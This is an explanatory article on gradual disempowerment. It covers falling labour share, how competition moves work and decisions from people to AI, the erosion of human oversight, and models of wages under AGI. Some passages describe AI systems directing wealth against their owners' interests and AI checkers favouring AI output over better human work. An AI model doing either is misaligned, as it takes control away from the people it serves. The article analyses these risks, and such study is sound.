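# Whether economic competition from AI could erode human influence while total output keeps growing

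## What it means to lose influence in a growing economy

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence that results when artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people step by step, without a sudden seizure of power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues introduced the term in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), contrasting it with the abrupt takeovers that dominate writing on AI risk. The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch had sketched similar slow scenarios some years earlier.

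People could lose economic influence through ordinary competition. Firms that use AI would undercut firms that rely on people, and AI systems would take over more and more of the work. Wages would then make up a smaller share of all income, and people who live on wages would have less say over what the economy produces. Output, the total value of goods and services produced, could keep growing throughout, possibly faster than ever, and most people might end up richer.

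Human influence here means people's ability to direct what resources are used for, and to change that direction later. A person who hands savings to a fund manager gives up a decision, but few would call that a loss of influence, because the person can take the money back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost influence over where civilisation is going. It counts the loss as permanent only if people will never have a realistic way to regain that influence. In such a future, parliaments and shareholders' meetings could keep their formal authority but have very little effect on what happens.

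### The size of an income and its share of the total

Economists usually measure output as gross domestic product (GDP). All spending on output is income for someone, so in theory a country's total income equals its output. In the United States, both are about $33 trillion a year, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). The labour share is the part of that income people receive as wages and benefits, and the capital share is the part that goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and other assets.

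An income can grow while its share of the total shrinks. Suppose people initially receive all the income in an economy, set at 100. Human income then grows 3% a year while total output grows 15% a year, a pace no large country has kept up for decades. After 30 years, human income is 100 × 1.03³⁰, or about 243, and output is 100 × 1.15³⁰, or about 6,621.

| Year | Human income | Total output | Human share |
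|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 10 | 134 | 405 | 33% |
| 20 | 181 | 1,637 | 11% |
| 30 | 243 | 6,621 | 3.7% |

After 30 years in which human income grows 3% a year and total output grows 15%, people are about 2.4 times richer but hold only 3.7% of income, even though nobody has taken anything from them. Their share halves roughly every six years. That pace depends only on the gap between the two growth rates, so a society with 5% growth in human income and 17% growth in output would lose its share almost as quickly, though its members would be more than four times richer after the same 30 years.

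The United States showed a very mild form of this pattern in 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Productivity and Costs* (2026) that hourly pay and benefits rose 1.0% after inflation over the year to the third quarter, while output per hour rose 2.1%. The labour share, which is the portion of output paid to workers, fell to 53.0% in the business sector outside farming, the lowest in a series that begins in 1947.

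The example does not specify who gets the other 96.3%. Under present law an AI system cannot own anything, so every dollar of income belongs to a person, or to a firm, government or other body that people control at least on paper. In one reading, AI systems have come to hold wealth or to direct it in practice, for instance by reinvesting profits in more data centres while the nominal owners cannot or do not intervene. In the other, a small group of people owns the AI systems and receives nearly all the income, and everyone else receives the 3.7%.

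Kulveit and colleagues discuss two very different possibilities: a few owners could hold the wealth, or AI systems could direct it themselves. In the first case, humans still direct the economy, although very few people have a say in it. A tax on the owners could in principle restore the balance. In the second case, a tax collector faces an opponent, or at least an institution, whose aims may match no person's. There are also cases in between, where an owner signs whatever the AI system recommends because checking the advice would take too long. The person then still owns the wealth, but the AI system effectively decides how to use it.

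### How people steer an economy now

People have several ways of directing an economy, and AI threatens them unequally.

Employees can strike, quit, or refuse a particular task. This gives them influence because the employer loses output, but they lose that influence once a machine can do the job at a similar price. Kulveit and colleagues put the labour share, the portion of income that goes to workers, at about 60%. That figure fits the second half of the twentieth century better than the present. Barr of the US Federal Reserve said in a speech that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026). Today's AI systems did not exist in 2001, so they cannot have started the decline.

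Consumers influence firms through their spending, because firms make what sells and customers can buy elsewhere or organise a boycott. Kulveit and colleagues put US consumer spending at about 70% of GDP. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, in *Shares of gross domestic product*, gives 67.9% for 2024, and its *Personal Consumption Expenditures* series shows spending at an annual rate of $22.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 68% of GDP. The 70% estimate is therefore about right, but the share was lower in the past, hovering around 60% from the early 1950s to the early 1980s.

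Ownership gives people economic influence even if they have no job. Shareholders elect boards and collect dividends, and savers choose whom to finance. This influence depends on protection against expropriation, which means taking property from its owners without their consent, by force or by changing the law.

Whoever owns a field or a power station can choose whether it serves a farm or a data centre, or refuse to sell. Supplies of land and energy are hard to expand quickly, so their owners have bargaining power that owners of more easily copied goods lack.

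Citizens can tax, regulate and redistribute through the governments they elect. A vote counts the same whatever the voter earns, so voting is the only channel of influence that does not operate through a market.

The first three channels depend on one another. Most households pay for their spending with wages, and households that save from their wages acquire shares and pensions. If wages disappeared, spending would soon fall and ownership would decline more slowly, unless people already owned enough to live on or the state sent them money.

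Influence can also shift from one channel to another while remaining with people. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis series, consumer spending fell from 71.9% of GDP in 1939 to 48.4% in 1944, during a war boom in which the economy grew much larger and Washington told much of American industry what to build. Consumers had less influence over what was produced, but an elected government had more, and by 1946 the consumer share was back at 63.4%. A falling share in one channel is therefore weak evidence of disempowerment until we know where the influence went and whether people can get it back.

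The same caution applies to the labour share. International Business Times reports that employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of US income in the third quarter of 2026, and that the country is heading for its first year below half since records began in 1929. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, in *Shares of gross domestic income*, puts the 1929 share at 49.5%, so this would be the first such year since 1929 rather than the first on record. The percentage is lower than the Bureau of Labor Statistics figure because the Bureau of Economic Analysis measures employees' compensation against the income of the whole economy, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves out farms, government, non-profit bodies and households.

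Neither statistic measures the human share. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, points out in *The false panic over workers declining share of income* that wages and salaries rose 68% between early 2015 and early 2026, while rental income rose 92%. Rental income in the national accounts includes the rent that homeowners would earn if they rented out their own houses. A good deal of the income share that workers lost therefore went to households as rental income, and some of those households include the same workers.

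### The argument in six steps

Kulveit and co-authors carry the idea beyond the economy, to states and culture. The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues, published a version in July 2025 as a position paper, a format for defending a view, under the title *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Their central term is alignment, the degree to which an AI system, or an institution, does what the people it serves want. The argument runs:

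1. Economies, states and other large systems now serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems aligned in two ways. They steer explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought in order to function.
3. AI that replaces this labour and thought weakens both kinds of steering, and results may drift away from what people want.
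4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will chase the rewards more effectively and make the outcomes worse.
5. The systems act on one another. Economic power buys influence over laws, for example, and favourable laws bring more economic power.
6. If the systems drift together, people end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and the loss is effectively irreversible.

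The authors call that end state an existential catastrophe.

The least familiar form of influence is implicit steering, which people have because institutions need their cooperation. A company that wants to dump waste in a river needs engineers, drivers and accountants who will go along with the plan. Any of them may object, leak the documents or leave, which acts as a safeguard even though nobody designed it as one. Similarly, a government that depends on taxpayers and soldiers has reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content, even where elections are a formality. Kulveit and colleagues say this influence is hard to notice because every society so far has had it.

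Nobody knows how strongly people's influence depends on their labour being needed. The plantation economies of the Americas depended on the labour of enslaved people, who had almost no say in them. Being needed gives people leverage only if they can also refuse to work. The claim about AI therefore applies only where workers are free to refuse. There, AI could take away their leverage by removing the need for their labour.

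In relative disempowerment, people keep or increase their wealth but control a shrinking share of the economy, as in the example of 3% and 15% growth. In absolute disempowerment, they lose so much economic power that they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment could become absolute if the prices of food, housing or energy rose with total output while human incomes lagged behind.

### What economics supports and what remains conjecture

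The arithmetic of shares holds for any pair of growth rates. The rest of the argument depends on assumptions, some of which economists have examined much more closely than others.

Wages have had the most attention. The usual thought experiment involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI that can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing capacity. Some models with AGI predict that wages fall to zero as a share of income. Kulveit and colleagues print one chart of this kind, which Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, traces to one of several scenarios by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In that scenario, tasks have a maximum complexity, so AI eventually masters them all and the wage share collapses. In another, tasks can become more complex without limit, and people keep their wage share, at least at first.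 The collapse follows from the assumption that task complexity has a limit, which one can reasonably doubt.

Economists can use theory to derive similar if-then statements for several other links. They can work out when income from machines would be enough to finance growth without workers' savings, how fast ownership concentrates at given rates of saving and return, and what happens to the price of land when richer bidders arrive. The size of these effects is much less certain because it depends on quantities that no one can observe yet.

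The claim that AI systems could come to hold wealth against their owners' interests depends on assumptions about how those systems will behave and what courts will let them do, which prices and technology alone do not settle. The political steps are even more speculative. It is an inference from history that governments would neglect citizens whose work and taxes they no longer need, and that failures in the economy, the state and culture would reinforce one another until nobody could reverse them.

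Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People in them slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real populations interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. The objection is fair against steps five and six, but it doesn't affect the economics of wages and ownership. It also doesn't show that resistance would succeed, since Jedlička claims only that the path could branch or reverse. Much would depend on timing, because a general strike has little force once employers no longer need the strikers.

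## How competition moves work and decisions from people to AI

Employers could stop needing people, one task at a time, even if no employer wants that result. Suppose several companies process insurance claims for a fee, and each spends $8 per claim on staff and $2 on offices and software. One company buys an AI system that reads the documents and drafts a decision, so its staff only check the drafts. It now spends $1 per claim on the AI, $3 on checking and the same $2 on offices and software, which lowers its total from $10 to $6.

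The company can now charge less than its rivals. If the going fee drops to $7, a rival that does everything by hand loses $3 on each claim. That rival can adopt the same system, find customers who will pay extra for human handling, or shrink. Once most companies adopt the system, competition brings the fee down towards $6 and the first company's extra profit disappears. Its managers then look for another saving, and human checking makes up half of the remaining cost.

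Suppose the AI gets 2% of claims wrong, the checkers catch every error, and managers consider checking only one claim in ten. Whether that would save money overall depends on how much an uncaught mistake costs the company.

| Way of working | AI and overheads | Staff | Uncaught mistakes | Total per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | $2.00 | $8.00 | – | $10.00 |
| AI drafts, people check every claim | $3.00 | $3.00 | $0.00 | $6.00 |
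| People check one in ten, a mistake costs $50 | $3.00 | $0.30 | $0.90 | $4.20 |
| People check one in ten, a mistake costs $200 | $3.00 | $0.30 | $3.60 | $6.90 |
| The same, but the AI errs half as often | $3.00 | $0.30 | $1.80 | $5.10 |

When a mistake costs the company $50, it saves money by dropping most human review. At $200 per mistake, it does better to review everything, but only until the AI's error rate halves. Competition therefore removes human review only where the review costs more than the mistakes it prevents, and the company counts only the mistakes it has to pay for. If the AI wrongly refuses a claim and the claimant never appeals, the company pays nothing. Courts and regulators can keep people in the process longer by making mistakes more expensive for the company.

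### Four pressures to adopt AI

Kulveit and colleagues name four pressures that would drive the change. One is competitive pressure, which the claims companies illustrate. They expect it to move decisions as well as work to AI. In their view, AI will make better and faster decisions about investment and supply chains, so a company that insists on strict human oversight would fall behind one that hands those decisions over.

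Scalability is the second pressure. A human expert takes years to train and can work only so many hours, whereas a company can run another copy of an AI system as soon as it has the computing capacity. Investors therefore have reason to favour businesses that can grow by adding copies over those that must hire people to grow.

The third pressure comes from gaps in regulation. Employers must respect minimum wages and safety rules and pay social contributions for workers, but they face few such costs for AI systems. If an employer owes 20% on top of wages, a worker paid $50,000 costs $60,000, so an AI system at $55,000 is cheaper even though it costs more than the worker's wage. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, so Kulveit and colleagues go too far when they describe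 AI as operating in a "regulatory vacuum", though the difference in taxes and labour law remains.

Finally, people and firms may stop investing in skills that they expect AI to make worthless. Students avoid the occupations affected, and employers take on fewer trainees. Some years later there are fewer skilled people to hire, so employers need AI more than they otherwise would. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) cites some recent figures that fit this account. In the studies it cites, junior employment in occupations exposed to AI fell by between 7.7% and 19%, through reduced hiring, while senior employment held steady. The same figures would appear if employers were simply using AI for junior tasks today, regardless of which skills they expected to need later.

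None of the four pressures requires bad intent. A manager who cuts costs, an investor who looks for growth, a legislature that updates the law slowly and a student who picks a safer career can all be acting sensibly. The process would work the same way even if the AI systems had no hidden aims and followed every instruction perfectly. Intent could matter most in regulation, because companies that profit from a gap in the law have a motive to lobby to keep it.

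### Gradual and sudden displacement

How quickly AI displaces people depends partly on whether they work alongside it or in separate firms that compete with it. Imas, Koh and Legg, researchers at Google DeepMind, built a model of this in which workers are either people or copies of an AI system. Workers differ in competence, meaning skill at the tasks themselves, and in coordination, meaning the ability to work with others. Coordination determines how well a firm performs as it grows.

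In the model's main example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. The model measures a team's competence by the harmonic mean of its average skills, which one low score pulls down sharply. A coder or writer working alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 on each skill, so its competence is 5. An AI system that scored 3 on both tasks would beat any of these workers alone but lose to the team. Tests that compare AI with single workers can therefore exaggerate how close it is to replacing a firm.

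Coordination limits a firm's size. Adding workers first raises output per worker, because they can specialise, and later lowers it, because messages get lost and attention runs out. In the example, the size with the highest output per worker is

best size = 1.75 / (1 − average coordination) − 1.

People with a coordination level of 0.75 work best in firms of six. At 0.96 the best firm size is about 43, and at 1 or above it has no limit.

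Imas and colleagues then improve the AI in two ways. A person and a copy of the AI each cost 1. In one case, people and AI work in the same firm, and the AI's score on both tasks rises from 3 to 3.4 while its coordination stays at 0.96. The firm starts with 4.58 human specialists (the model allows fractions) and smoothly reduces that number to zero as the AI's score reaches about 3.30.

In the other case, human-only firms compete with AI firms. The AI's score stays at 4 on both tasks while its coordination rises from 0.80. A human-only firm of six produces 13.8 per person. By the model's formula, an AI firm produces 12.2 per copy at coordination of 0.80, 13.7 at 0.85 and 14.1 at 0.86. All twelve specialists in this small economy have jobs until the AI firms' output per copy matches the human-only firms' output per person, near 0.85. Then the human-only firms all disappear at once, and all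 twelve specialists lose their jobs.

The general result, which the authors prove for a single type of human worker, turns on whether mixing people and AI is productive. If every mixed firm does better than the weighted average of an all-human and an all-AI firm, employers shed people gradually. If every mixed firm does worse, for instance because the more competent workers also coordinate better, firms employ only people or only AI. Human firms then survive as long as

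output per person / lowest wage people accept > output per AI copy / cost of running a copy,

with each firm at its best size. Before that point people can keep their jobs by accepting lower pay, so employment figures could look healthy almost until the collapse. Better AI coordination can also turn the first situation into the second, in which case a slow decline would come before a sudden one.

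These results depend on strong assumptions. New firms can enter any industry freely, every active firm just breaks even, anyone can rent unlimited identical copies of the AI at a fixed price, and people's skills never change. The model compares different levels of AI capability and does not include time, so "sudden" means that a small improvement in AI has a large effect. The change would happen more slowly if that improvement took five years, or if customers had long contracts with human firms. Imas and colleagues stress that the results are not forecasts.

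They also judge that today's AI coordinates too poorly to produce giant AI firms. They cite estimates that the output of a team of AI agents grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the team raises output by roughly 40% to 60%. Unlimited growth would need a power above 1. The estimates leave out the value of finishing sooner, which is one of the main reasons to use many agents.

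### Doing the work and making the decisions

Losing employment is different from losing control, even if the same competition causes both. A firm could employ nobody and still do exactly what its human owners chose, or it could keep all its staff and let AI make nearly every decision.

A hypothetical manufacturer employs buyers to choose its suppliers. An AI system starts by comparing bids and recommending one, and the buyers agree with it 98 times in 100. Because they disagree so rarely, it is reasonable for managers to let the system place orders below $10,000 without approval, and later below $100,000. After a few years, the shareholders are the same and the buyers still have their jobs, but nobody at the company can explain why it dropped a supplier.

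Employees have already begun to move from doing tasks to supervising them. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) reports this shift across different uses of generative AI, the kind that produces text, code or images. Some customer service staff, for example, now monitor a customer's exchange with a chatbot instead of talking to the customer themselves. The findings come from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study, for which researchers conducted dozens of interviews between 2023 and 2025 at more than 20 companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing.

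The companies were mostly large and well established, and the interviewees were often managers rather than the people whose jobs had changed. AI agents, which carry out a series of actions on their own, came up only near the end of the research. Armstrong and Shah found no consistent effect on skills. Some tools reduced the expertise a job required, while others left it unchanged or increased it. Employers also had a good deal of choice in how they used AI. One technology company used a language model to sort customers' questions but older, scripted software to write the replies, because the model's output was unpredictable.

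A supervisor makes a real decision only if they can say no and sometimes do. Mitchell and co-authors argue that using AI agents weakens this ability. An agent asks for approval so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve. It also produces plans, messages and results faster than anyone can read them. Users no longer practise the task themselves, so they lose the skill needed to notice mistakes. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem as an irony of automation, in which the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

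Mitchell and colleagues report early signs of this among experienced software developers, who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes automated tests. Their work is a position paper that draws on decades of research into older kinds of automation, and it does not measure how far oversight has declined inside companies. They propose remedies such as rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and building deliberate pauses into the software. These all take time, so a company facing the prices in the claims example would adopt them only where mistakes are expensive.

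Supervisory jobs may not last either. In the model of Imas and colleagues, some people are poor at the tasks but good at helping others work together. When AI surpasses everyone at the tasks but still coordinates badly, these coordinators become more valuable than the specialists. Once AI's coordination ability passes a threshold (1 in the model), some of the coordinators lose their jobs while the specialists keep theirs. Coordination's only effect in the model is to make a team more productive, but a company might keep a human manager for other reasons, such as having someone to hold responsible.

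### Why dependence is costly to reverse

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that people would give up control to AI through many small decisions, each of which saves time or money, and that taking it back would become steadily harder. In its account, AI systems start with emails and administration and go on to run projects, departments and supply chains. Once they set the pace of business, companies need still more AI to keep up. The paper compares the result to a power grid, which nobody can switch off without enormous harm.

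Returning to manual processing would be expensive for the claims company. If it handles 500,000 claims a year and pays an average salary of $40,000, it needed 100 people when they did everything by hand. With AI processing the claims and people checking one in ten, it needs about four. Suppose the fee has fallen to $4.20, the new cost per claim when a mistake costs $50. If the company went back to manual processing at $10 a claim, it would lose $5.80 on each one, or $2.9 million a year, and would first have to find and train about 96 people.

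A law that made every company restore human checks on the same day would remove the price disadvantage, at least against domestic rivals, but it would not supply trained staff. If the industry had hired few trainees for ten years, there might be hardly anyone left to teach new ones. Customers and suppliers could also have automated by then, with offers arriving and expiring within seconds. A company with human staff would then be too slow to respond, even if it accepted the extra cost.

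Reversal is still possible despite both obstacles. A government could pay for training, keep some manual capacity in reserve or require companies to practise working without AI. It would have to start before experienced staff retired. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how people could pass the point where recovery is realistic, but they do not estimate when that might happen or how likely it is.

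### How much AI can do now

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in a paper of the same name in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its own model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Two other leading models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

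That is roughly a sixteenfold rise in 13 months, although the best model still falls short on more than half of the projects. A client who cannot tell which results are good has to check them all, so at this success rate AI would take over much of the work but not the reviewing. Freelance projects also come with a brief and a clear end, which much of the work inside companies lacks.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. Its staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees, and no model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two score nearly the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research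 tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings.

The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. In the last stage of the claims example, a company that wants to save on human review may have one AI system check another's work. If the checker shares this preference, it will pass work that a person would have sent back.

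Anthropic's operations show how far the change can go in a company that builds AI. Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported on in October. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing the code themselves. Someone who spent 20 minutes a day reading new code in 2024 would need 15 hours to read 45 times as much at the same speed, so it is no longer practical for people to read all of it closely. The amount of useful software has not necessarily grown by the same factor.

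In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models. By this estimate, people still led about three quarters of the research and development, even though AI was writing nearly all of the code. People's share was falling fast, but Anthropic has strong reasons to adopt AI early.

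### Whether slow adoption prevents the outcome

Most companies are moving far more slowly. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy cites a 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation, in which eight in ten senior executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity in their organisations. Armstrong and Shah note that in 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. Both the technology and the number of radiologists have grown since.

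In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) regard advanced AI as a transformative technology, but expect the speed at which people and organisations change to limit its effects more than the speed of AI progress does. Companies have to redesign jobs, reorganise their data and learn which results they can trust. Narayanan and Kapoor set out the underlying view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

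Their argument is about pace, and a slower pace alone would only postpone the loss of influence. Suppose people now make every decision in an industry. If their share falls by 10% a year, they will make fewer than half of the decisions after seven years. At 2% a year, that takes 35 years. As long as each handover to AI saves money and nobody reverses it, people's share will keep falling.

A delay of decades could still change the outcome, because voters and legislatures would see what was happening while people still had the skills and bargaining power to respond. Kapoor and colleagues themselves call for serious institutional reform and more work on resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks. Some obstacles might also be permanent. A law can require a doctor to approve a treatment, and some customers will always pay to deal with a person. But a doctor who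 signs a recommendation without reading it also satisfies the law, so the requirement protects human influence only if doctors have the time and knowledge to refuse.

The slow part of adopting AI is rebuilding a company that already has staff, habits and old software. A new company can avoid this by starting with AI, and can then take the older one's customers. Human firms disappear this way in the sudden version of the model by Imas, Koh and Legg. They cite research showing that start-ups built around AI have flatter hierarchies and employ 25% fewer people than others founded at the same time, so these firms need fewer staff but are far from doing without them.

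The clearest evidence comes from online freelance platforms, where Imas and colleagues report that the number of jobs and freelancers' earnings both fell after generative AI arrived. Freelancers mostly work alone, so a client can replace one without reorganising anything. This supports the view that the need to reorganise slows AI's effects, and suggests how quickly AI can displace people where no reorganisation is needed. At the other extreme, people in hospitals and banks will probably keep their roles for longer, because a newcomer needs licences, years of records and the public's trust before it can compete.

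## What happens to wages and labour's share of income

If AI could do every job in the economy, no employer would pay a person more than the AI would cost. People might still earn more than they did before AI, but their pay would become a tiny share of all income. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, derives this result in *We Won't be Missed* (2025).

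### How the model works

Restrepo divides the economy into kinds of work, such as accounting or roofing. People and computers can both contribute to each kind:

work done = hours of human labour + (compute used / compute needed to replace one hour).

Suppose it takes 5 units of compute to replace an hour of an accountant's work. Then 20 hours from accountants and 50 units of compute produce 30 hours' worth of accounting. For physical work, compute also includes the energy the machines use.

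The model has two premises. The first is that AGI exists, so a finite amount of compute can replace an hour of any work, though that amount may be so large that nobody would pay for it. The second is that total compute keeps growing without limit. Restrepo also assumes that doubling every kind of work doubles output, and that markets are competitive, so workers and owners of compute receive what they add to output.

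Bottleneck work must expand, or become ever more costly, for output to keep growing. Restrepo's possible examples include producing energy, delivering goods, advancing science and keeping order. Supplementary work can stay fixed in amount while the economy keeps growing, without its price rising out of control. Crafts, hospitality and the work of judges might belong here, although Restrepo stresses that the boundary depends on what people want in future. Human hours are limited, so an economy that keeps growing must eventually use AI in all bottleneck work, though some supplementary work may remain exclusively human.

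An invented economy of ten people who build houses shows how competition from AI affects pay. Each house takes one year of design and one year of construction, and anyone can do either.

| What AI can do | Compute | Houses per year | Pay per person, in houses | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 5 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Design | 170 | 10 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Design and construction | 170 | 50 | 0.75 | 15% |
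| Design and construction | 1,970 | 500 | 0.75 | 1.5% |

Without AI, five people design and five build. Suppose AI then learns to do a year's design work with 1 unit of compute. All ten people move to construction and finish ten houses. Design needs only 10 of the 170 units of compute, so the rest sits idle and competition drives the price of compute to zero. The builders receive all the income, one house each.

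Next, AI learns to do construction, using 3 units of compute for a year's work. A house now takes 4 units, so each unit is worth a quarter of a house. A builder's year of work saves 3 units, so the builder earns three quarters of a house. Nobody would pay more, because compute could do the same job for that price. Together the ten builders save 30 units, and the economy produces (170 + 30) / 4 = 50 houses.

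Restrepo proves that any economy that meets his assumptions ends up with the same kind of equation. If all work is bottleneck work, it is

Y = A × (Q + H).

Y is output, Q is total compute, H is human work measured as the compute needed to replace it, and A is output per unit of compute. In the example, A is a quarter and H is 30. Extra compute was useless without more builders when only people could build, but production is now additive, so each extra unit of compute adds a quarter of a house however many builders there are.

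### Why wages stay positive but stop keeping up

Compute remains scarce in this model, so a person who does a job frees some for other uses. That saving gives human work its value and also limits pay, even for supplementary work such as pottery. If potters charged more than the cost of the compute needed to replace them, customers would buy from machines.

Better software lowers the limit. If AI needed only 1 unit of compute for a year of construction, builders would earn half a house. They could not earn less in this economy, because they could always go back to designing and building without AI. Restrepo proves more generally that total wages never fall below their level before AI, as long as compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Wages may fall below that level if people also need land or energy that AI firms want.

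The labour share has no such floor. Take A = 1 and human work worth 100 units of compute.

| Compute | Output | Wage bill | Labour share | Output lost if half of all workers stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 100 | 9% | 4.5% |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 100 | 1% | 0.5% |

Workers receive the same pay in every row, but a strike that would cut output by a quarter in the first row would barely reduce it in the last. Restrepo's title refers to this change, since half of us could stop working in his AGI economy without causing the collapse that would follow today. Pay is therefore a poor guide to influence, because it can hold steady while workers lose the ability to withhold something valuable.

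The outcome would be different if production still needed both people and compute. Suppose output were the square root of Q × H, a simple textbook form in which each input makes the other more productive. As compute grew from 100 to 10,000, the wage bill would rise from 50 to 500 and labour would keep half of all income. A strike by half of the workers would reduce output by 29% at any level of compute.

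Restrepo cites estimates that the human brain can perform about 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹. Eight billion brains would therefore have between 8,000 and 8 million times the capacity of all computers. If computing capacity doubled every year, it would match that of all human brains in 13 to 23 years, and each later doubling would roughly halve the labour share. But a job may need much less compute than a brain has, and the share would then fall sooner.

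Wages can also keep growing while the share disappears. In an extension of the model, AI does scientific research as well, which raises the output from each unit of compute. The growth rates become

growth of technology = growth of compute / β

growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β),

where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If compute grows 20% a year and β is 2, technology improves 10% a year. Wages rise at the same 10%, but output grows 30%. Workers would double their pay roughly every seven years and still end up with almost none of the total.

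### What comparative advantage protects

A common reply is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Each should concentrate on the goods it can make by giving up the least of other goods. By analogy, people could work where AI's lead is smallest and trade with it.

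The principle holds in the example with houses. Replacing a designer takes 1 unit of compute and replacing a builder takes 3, so people do best as builders. If all ten people designed instead, the economy would complete 45 houses rather than 50. Comparative advantage determines which job is best for people and ensures that it pays something.

However, it doesn't reserve that job for people. Building 50 houses takes 50 years of construction work, and people supply ten of those years while AI supplies the other 40. When the economy builds 500 houses, people's ten years are only 2% of the construction work. Restrepo compares this to trade between a small country and a very large one. The large country makes both goods and sets their relative price, so the small one can still sell its product but has almost no effect on the market. People could remain the sole suppliers only in supplementary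 work.

### Wages that rise before they fall

In the same example, pay doubles when AI learns design, then falls by a quarter when it learns construction. Automation can raise wages for a time because it makes the economy richer while people still have tasks that only they can do. In Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages collapse once no such tasks remain. Rising pay in the early years is therefore not evidence that pay won't fall later.

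Restrepo adds that the path of wages depends on what holds automation back. If compute is scarce, employers replace people only once it becomes worth the cost. Workers leave each task gradually, and wages change without sudden jumps, with some temporary declines. If compute is plentiful but the right software is missing, employers automate each task as soon as AI can do it. People whose tasks AI can't yet do can earn very high wages, which drop suddenly when AI learns the last of those tasks. Restrepo thinks the real transition could mix the two.

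The path to AGI also affects who gains. In their *Discussion* (2025) of Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian doubt that AGI would benefit today's workers. Restrepo proves that wages end up higher than in an economy with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated, so wages could still fall from their current level. Builders who now earn a full house each could drop to three quarters of a house and still earn more than their grandparents did. Thompson and colleagues also cite evidence that wages have tended to fall when automation took over workers' most expert tasks.

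### Why machines have so far complemented workers

Past machines could replace people only in some tasks. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms swap one input for another when their relative prices change. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is about 2. If they use only 5% more, it is about 0.5. Economists call inputs gross substitutes when the elasticity is above one and gross complements when below one.

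The elasticity determines whether adding machines raises or lowers the labour share. Suppose workers start with 60% of income and the elasticity stays constant.

| Elasticity | Labour share after machines per worker double | After a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 99% |
| 0.92 | 61% | 69% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 51% | 13% |
| Unlimited | 43% | 1% |

As owners add machines, the return on each machine falls. If the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour is below one, the return falls so fast that the owners' share of income shrinks. If it is above one, the return falls slowly enough that their share rises.

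In *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), David Autor of MIT and B.N. Kausik estimate the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for eleven other industrial countries combined. Other studies' estimates range from about 0.5 to 1.5. On most of these estimates, capital has complemented labour, so adding machines of the old kind should have raised labour's share of income.

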